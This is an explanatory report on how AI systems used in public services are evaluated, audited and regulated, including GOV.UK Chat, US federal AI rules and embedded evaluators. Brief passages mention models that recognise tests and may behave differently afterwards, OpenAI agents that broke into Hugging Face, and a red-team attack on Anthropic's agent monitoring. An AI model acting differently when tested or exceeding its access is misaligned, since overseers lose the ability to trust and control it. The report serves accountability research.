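Britain's Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat to answer questions using the official guidance on the government's website. The system searches the guidance for relevant passages, and one of Anthropic's Claude models writes an answer from them, with links to the sources. Separate filters check the question and the answer.

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest test to 90% in the latest. Subject experts and automated tools judged the answers, and an answer counted as accurate only if it met every standard for published guidance. Many of the answers judged inaccurate addressed only part of the question. Users made 508 known attempts to trick the chatbot into giving inappropriate answers, all of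 which failed.

This is more than most public bodies publish, and because the marking was strict, the 90% accuracy figure is better than it sounds. In the second pilot, the team reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions that the chatbot was meant to handle. If the 90% comes from those, its margin of error is about 1.6 percentage points. The chatbot answered only 88% of such questions. If the accuracy figure covers only the answers it gave, about 79% of these questions got a fully accurate answer.

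The service became available to all users of the government's app on 26 March 2026, without publicity, so that the team could watch how people used it. Automated monitoring flags possible safety and quality problems for people to review, according to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). By the official launch in May, the chatbot had handled more than 15,000 questions. The Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports "the same level of performance" as in the pilot but gives no new accuracy figure. At the pilot's rate, roughly one in ten answers would have fallen short on accuracy.

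Outsiders soon found misleading answers. The Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), a British charity initiative, asked the chatbot whether capital gains tax could be due on a house given to a sister. The chatbot said no, although the tax can apply as if the owner had sold the house at market value. It also told someone with a £33,000 pension that there was no need to repay a heating payment. That is right only if other income does not take the total above £35,000, a threshold the answer mentioned after a confident "No". A user who relied on that answer might have kept a payment she owed. LITRG's *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026) reports accuracy below 90% on the group's own tax questions, from a much smaller sample.

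LBC's *New government AI chatbot accused of offering 'misleading' tax advice* reports that the tax campaigner Dan Neidle asked the chatbot whether a pay rise from £99,000 would affect his tax-free childcare. The chatbot replied that the scheme had no upper income limit, although the limit is £100,000. Like successes in red teaming, such examples are little evidence of average performance, but they do show that an average of 90% "across all topics" can hide serious errors on one of the topics people ask about most.

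Ian Murray, the minister responsible, told *The Times* that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". The Government Digital Service's posts compare the chatbot with consumer AI assistants, which it outperformed on questions about government. They do not compare it with call-centre staff. To support the minister's claim, experts would have to mark the chatbot's and the staff's answers to the same questions.

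Many people would otherwise ask a consumer assistant, so that comparison matters too. The Open Data Institute found that these assistants were generally accurate on British public services but sometimes badly wrong, and less accurate when told to be brief. They also rarely admitted to not knowing an answer, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*. GOV.UK Chat left 12% of questions unanswered, which may therefore be partly a strength.

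Monitoring cannot show what people do with the chatbot's answers. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* reports that the government keeps conversation logs for 12 months but stores them separately from users' identities. This protects privacy but prevents the tax authority from checking whether people who received a wrong answer then filed a wrong return. LITRG advises users to take screenshots, because taxpayers remain responsible for their own returns.

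### The UK register and the asylum tools

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is Britain's public register of algorithms in government. An entry describes what a tool does, who supplies it, how the owner tested it and what could go wrong. DSIT's entry for its chatbot, *GOV.UK Chat*, names the exact model and explains how DSIT used AI graders, expert review and red teaming to test it. But in June 2026 the entry still described tests of an earlier version and a four-week trial with at most 2,000 users, although the service had by then opened to everyone with the app.

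In March 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee criticised slow progress in publishing entries on the register. Some tools with much greater consequences than GOV.UK Chat are still missing from it. Home Office caseworkers use one AI tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search policy on the countries people have fled, and neither is on the register, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026). Both run on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

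In the Home Office's pilot of the summaries, 9% were inaccurate or incomplete, and staff removed them. The department nevertheless gave the tool to all asylum caseworkers in April 2026. Open Rights Group reports that spot checks since then have found a higher error rate than the pilot, and that experts checked just 0.3% of the summaries written between April and July. At that rate, experts would check 30 of every 10,000 summaries. If 9% of all summaries were faulty, a sample of 30 could easily include anywhere from zero to six faulty ones, so the checks could miss a serious change in the error rate.

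Open Rights Group campaigns to ban AI from immigration decisions, but it draws on ministers' answers to Parliament and official replies to information requests. Applicants do not learn that AI summarised their interview, so someone whose summary omits a threat against her family may appeal against a refusal without discovering why the official overlooked the threat.

### What the American rules require

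The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets rules for AI in federal agencies in memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025. The strictest apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. Having a person approve the decision does not exempt the system. The OMB memo presumes that certain uses are high-impact, including detecting benefit fraud and deciding who is eligible. Before using such a system, an agency must:

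- test it in a way that reflects expected results in the real world. An agency that cannot see inside a supplier's model must query the service and examine its answers, or have the supplier run the agency's test data.
- complete an impact assessment that compares the expected benefits with the existing process. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk.

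After deployment, the agency must monitor the system for harm and for changes in the model, data or use. It must also train the staff who operate it, arrange human oversight, and offer a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. If a change makes earlier tests misleading, the system needs a new assessment, as the replacement model in the benefits example would.

These requirements meet many of the critics' demands, but they have exceptions. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them, though the agency should still follow the requirements where it can.

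Systems that only inform people may fall outside the definition, even though wrong advice can harm a claimant as much as a wrong decision. An agency running a federal equivalent of the benefits assistant could argue that its advice is not the basis for any decision, since a caseworker decides using the form the claimant later submits. According to GOV.UK Chat's register entry, there is similarly nothing to review on appeal because the system makes no decisions.

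### What agencies had done by the deadline

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the system. Their use of AI grew quickly before that deadline. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. Across the government, agencies listed about 3,600 AI uses for 2025, nearly 70% more than a year earlier. Part of the increase reflects fuller reporting. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that NASA's total rose from 18 to 425 without a major change in what it did.

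FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared some of their answers with their inventories:

| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in the required information for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or returned them to development |
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use |
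| NASA | Reported safeguards for its one high-impact use, but its inventory showed monitoring in progress and no completed independent review |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one system as not high-impact; had not met every requirement for the one still deployed |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses, two Microsoft Copilot products |
| Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice, Transportation | Gave no reply and had posted no updated inventory |

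The rule had some effect, since Veterans Affairs withdrew four uses and Labor said it had paused or stopped any that fell short. But an agency can fill in a field without having run a good test. The 90 uses also excluded the chat tools that the department's inspectors criticised, because the department had never labelled them high-impact.

FedScoop found that few agencies were using waivers. The Department of Energy had one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Waivers may be rare because reclassifying a system is easier than obtaining a waiver, rather than because agencies met the requirements. An agency that reclassifies a system must document its reasons, but it then doesn't have to follow the required practices or renew the decision each year. Reclassification may be correct for a general office assistant, provided someone checks what staff use it for.

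The Department of Homeland Security, which has more than 50 high-impact AI uses at various stages, published its updated inventory in July, three months late. The border agency had downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safeguards it had previously listed. In FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers*, Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, called this change possibly "the most troubling".

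Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) moved a licence-plate tool back to "pilot" status, although the tool had been operational since September 2025. It also disclosed that officers had been using AI translation in immigration interviews for about a year. A mistranslated answer could affect whether someone can stay in the country, and the person interviewed may be the least able to notice the error. The department marked the appeal process as not applicable for an airport screening tool that it had just reclassified as high-impact.

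ICE also retired its "Hurricane Score", which it had used since February 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely people were to abscond during their immigration cases. The inventory gives the retirement date, but without published test results nobody outside the agency can tell whether the score was accurate or how many people it misjudged.

Agencies can also narrow what the rules cover before a system reaches the inventory. M-25-21 presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for the decision. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI that supports the evaluation of applicants probably falls outside that category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). But if a recruiter reads only the 20 applications that the AI ranked highest out of 500, the AI has in effect rejected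 the other 480, even if the recruiter makes the final choice.

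## Is the shortfall one of method, or of access and duty?

There are two explanations for the weak testing of AI systems in hospitals, banks and benefits offices. One is that nobody yet knows how to test these systems well. The other is that adequate methods exist, but outsiders can't access the systems, deployers lack staff and companies don't share their results.

One way to tell whether a failure was one of method, or of access and duty, is to ask whether a competent person with full access could have found it with the methods available at the time. Researchers at the University of Michigan found the sepsis tool's failure by checking it against their own hospital's records. The inspectors of the veterans' hospitals had no record of which notes staff had written with AI, so a better test would not have helped them. The methods themselves fall short in other cases, because even with full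 access nobody could rule out a one-in-a-billion failure by testing, or be sure that a model that recognises a test will behave the same way afterwards.

### What researchers recommend

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice published from 2020 to 2025. It extracted 730 recommendations and sorted them by stage of the work, with many belonging to more than one stage. Of the recommendations, 44% concerned reporting and transparency, 26% test design, and 21% reliability and validity. Only 5% concerned monitoring after release.

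Researchers therefore ask for disclosure most often, but they do not neglect method. The count also leans towards disclosure because the review looked for papers that proposed reporting standards as well as papers that proposed tests. Recommending that developers publish a test's settings is also easier than inventing a valid test. The low figure for monitoring is harder to discount, though it may reflect the intended readers, since 38 of the papers addressed developers and only one addressed the users of AI systems.

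Reuel and colleagues also collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. In 96.5% of cases, the record lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. Where developers and outsiders had both reported on the same model and benchmark, the outsiders' records contained about 17% of the basic settings and the developers' contained none. Some settings may appear in a company's report but not in this database, which draws partly on leaderboards.

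For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result. When Reuel and colleagues could compare organisations on the same measure, the scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 comparisons. The threshold doesn't account for chance, and the organisations may have run the test differently. Without the test settings, a reader can't tell whether the test is unreliable or the testers did different things, so poor disclosure can hide a fault in the method.

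### What developers publish

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41. The drop is weaker evidence of growing secrecy than it appears, because 55 of the questions were new, others had become stricter, and only seven companies submitted their own reports, down from 14. But some companies did withdraw information they had published before.

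The answers on testing are more useful than the total:

| What the company made public | Companies (of 13) |
|---|---|
| Results of ability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts to repeat the ability tests | 2 |
| Results of risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Names of outside parties hired to test for risks | 5 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| How far test questions overlap with training data | 0 |

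Companies have a commercial reason to publish ability scores, which help sell the model, while risk results may help someone sue them. A buyer would need to know how much the tests overlap with the training data to judge contamination, but no company disclosed this adequately. Usage was also among the topics companies disclosed least. No company gave detailed figures on how much people used its main model, so outsiders can't turn reports of harm into rates.

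In the index, which covers models that were current in May 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. A company can evidently disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM said its model cost about $10 million, so it may have less to protect than a company that spent far more.

### What in-house testing misses

Even a developer that published everything would still have chosen which tests to run. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, distinguishes between testing by the company, by a contractor it hires, and by independent outsiders. Outsiders have no stake in the result and can respond quickly when a problem emerges. There are also far more of them, with kinds of expertise that no company employs. A developer may employ excellent programmers, for example, but nobody who has handled an appeal over food benefits.

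Limited access hinders independent evaluators. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) reports that developers decide who can examine a model and in what form, and that researchers who probe one without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. The paper cites calls for a "safe harbour", a promise not to punish research done in good faith. It also cites surveys of the field which found that auditors lack shared standards and tools, so removing the legal threats would solve only part of the problem.

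### What each level of access reveals

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) surveyed practice up to December 2025 and concluded that most outside evaluators get the same access as any customer. What evaluators can find depends on which of four things the company lets them examine.

An evaluator using the public interface types questions and reads the answers. This was enough to find the asthma failure in ChatGPT Health and the wrong tax advice from GOV.UK Chat. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls this "black-box" access the necessary minimum, because it shows what the system does rather than how its documents describe it. The paper also considers the results faithful to how the system would behave in practice, but that claim is weaker now that some models recognise tests. An evaluator who gets a safe answer also can't tell whether the model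 produced it or a filter blocked an unsafe one.

An evaluator who tests a version without safeguards learns what the model could do if someone bypassed its filters. This matters most for misuse, such as help with fraud or a cyberattack. A hospital mainly needs to know how the complete product behaves with its filters on, because that is the version its patients will encounter.

Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) explain in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can see a model's internal numbers can mount stronger attacks, study how it arrives at an answer, and train it further to see what might be hidden in it. The experiments that suppressed a model's awareness of being tested needed this kind of access.

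Usage records and internal documents show what people actually ask, how often the system fails and whether the company's own tests found problems it did not publish. They are the most relevant to a benefits office and the hardest to share, because they contain private conversations. To learn what happened to claimants afterwards, an evaluator would also need the agency's files.

With deeper access, an auditor could leak trade secrets or give attackers a way in. Deeper audits also cost more. Brundage and colleagues loosely estimate $300,000 to $600,000 for a basic audit of a few weeks to a few months, in which the auditor takes much of what the company says on trust. For about $1 million or more, auditors could repeat a sample of the company's own tests and confirm that the model they examined is the one customers get. This could expose a company that published only its favourable results,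 but it would miss problems in whatever the auditors did not sample. Two stricter levels, meant to catch deliberate deception, were not yet feasible. Several of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that test AI companies and would gain from more auditing.

A large developer can afford these sums, but few county benefits offices can. Offices that use the same product could share an audit, provided their rules and claimants are similar enough for the findings to apply to all of them.

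### Evaluators inside the company

An embedded evaluator works inside the developer, usually in its offices, with roughly an employee's access to systems, documents and staff. Inspectors already work this way in banking, nuclear power and meat production. The first trial at an AI company took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial found several previously unknown weaknesses. This is good evidence that access was the obstacle there, because attacking a system to find its weaknesses is an old method.

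In the second trial, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. They had only partial access, and could not question the model involved or examine the infrastructure data directly. They also had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. More access would have removed those restrictions, but it would also have given them even more material to analyse.

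Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to admit embedded evaluators, and the heads of xAI and Microsoft have expressed general support. The value of these promises depends on their terms. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access, a detailed public report at least every quarter, and a right for the company to redact sensitive details but not unwelcome findings. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, report that disputes over publication have already begun, and fear that evaluation on the developers' terms will become normal. They belong to organisations that promote or carry out independent evaluation, so they too have an interest in the outcome.

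On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary White House accord that covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. No court can enforce it. The federal government also relies on voluntary agreements with developers to test new models before release.

### What the law requires, and of whom

Binding rules are on their way, but most of them apply to the companies that build the largest models.

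| Law | Whom it binds | Main duty | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 72 and 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Monitor the system in use and report serious incidents | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety plans and report safety incidents | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers of frontier models | Hire an independent auditor every year | 2028 |
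| California SB 813 | Evaluators who want official status | Show expertise, independence and documented methods | 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors | Register with the state | 2029 |

The European law comes closest to covering hospitals, banks and agencies. Its high-risk category includes systems that assess creditworthiness, judge eligibility for public benefits or prioritise emergency patients, as well as many medical devices. Article 72 requires the provider, which puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, to collect and analyse data on the system's performance for as long as it is in use. Article 73 gives the provider at most 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it, or 10 if someone may have died as a result. The EU has postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and until 2 August 2028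 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The deployer has lighter duties. It must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, watch how it performs and report serious incidents. A deployer can also become a provider. A hospital that turned a general chat tool into a system for ranking emergency patients could take on a provider's full duties, even though it did not build the tool.

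If the invented benefits assistant were in Europe, the contractor or the agency would be the provider, depending on whose name the product carried. But the assistant only explains the rules, so it might not count as high-risk. Even if it did, a missed deduction for travel costs would probably not be a "serious incident", which covers events such as death, serious damage to health and breaches of fundamental rights. The law would cover the error mainly through Article 72, and only if the provider thought to collect the right data.

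The four American laws in the table are further removed from such cases, because none of them makes a hospital, bank or agency test anything. Illinois requires an audit of whether a developer complies with the law's requirements, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A developer could pass that audit every year even if its model gave wrong advice about food benefits. California will certify evaluators but, as Kalkar and colleagues point out, SB 813 does not oblige anyone to use one. American deployers must still follow their own sectors' rules, such as M-25-21 for federal agencies. They often rely on what the supplier tells them, as British banks do for most of their important bought-in systems.

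Kalkar and colleagues would tie independent evaluation to a particular use of a model instead of to the model itself. A company may use the same model to screen job applicants and to draft emails, but only the screening may need an outside check. Each finding would apply to one version, one purpose and one group of users, and would lapse when any of these changed. This would suit hospitals and benefits offices much better than a certificate for the model. It would also require far more evaluations, and the field is already short of evaluators.

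### Audits before the methods are settled

Without an agreed way to test a system, an auditor can check only whether the company did what it said it would do. In the benefits example, an auditor could truthfully certify that the contractor ran 500 questions, kept the results and repeated the test after the update. This would reassure the agency even though claimants would still lose money. Brundage and colleagues favour audits but warn that they could become "a checkbox exercise".

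Official guidance on method is not finished. NIST's framework for designing tests was still a draft open for comment in August 2026. Even a final version would be voluntary, and auditors would still need a rule for which scores should fail a product. NIST also has a "Zero Draft" project to help write formal standards faster, and *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* lists it among the work that others should build on.

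Supporters of early duties reply that the methods will not improve until someone has to use them. A yearly audit creates paying customers for better tests, and auditors can spot failures that recur across several companies, which no single developer can do. The United States began certifying aircraft under a 1926 law, decades before aviation had mature safety statistics. Industry leaders championed the law because they believed aviation could not reach its full commercial potential without federal action on safety standards.

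Who pays the auditors determines whether that demand produces better tests or just easier ones. The energy company Enron had an auditor, as the law required, and still collapsed in an accounting scandal. Auditors who earn most of their income from a few large clients have a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a non-profit "auditor of auditors", working to government-approved standards, that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Like Kalkar and colleagues, they also look for ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine. Casper and colleagues add a simpler safeguard, which is for auditors to state what access they had and which methods they used, so that readers can tell a three-week test through the public interface from an examination of the company's records.

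Without waiting for better methods, a law or purchasing contract could require a supplier to announce each change of model, keep the old version running while the customer repeats its own tests, and hand over the logs. A hospital or agency could use all three now, if it had someone to do the work. The case against early audits is strongest for claims that nobody can yet test, such as how a model behaves when it detects no sign of monitoring, because an auditor who approved such a claim would be relying on the company's own assessment.
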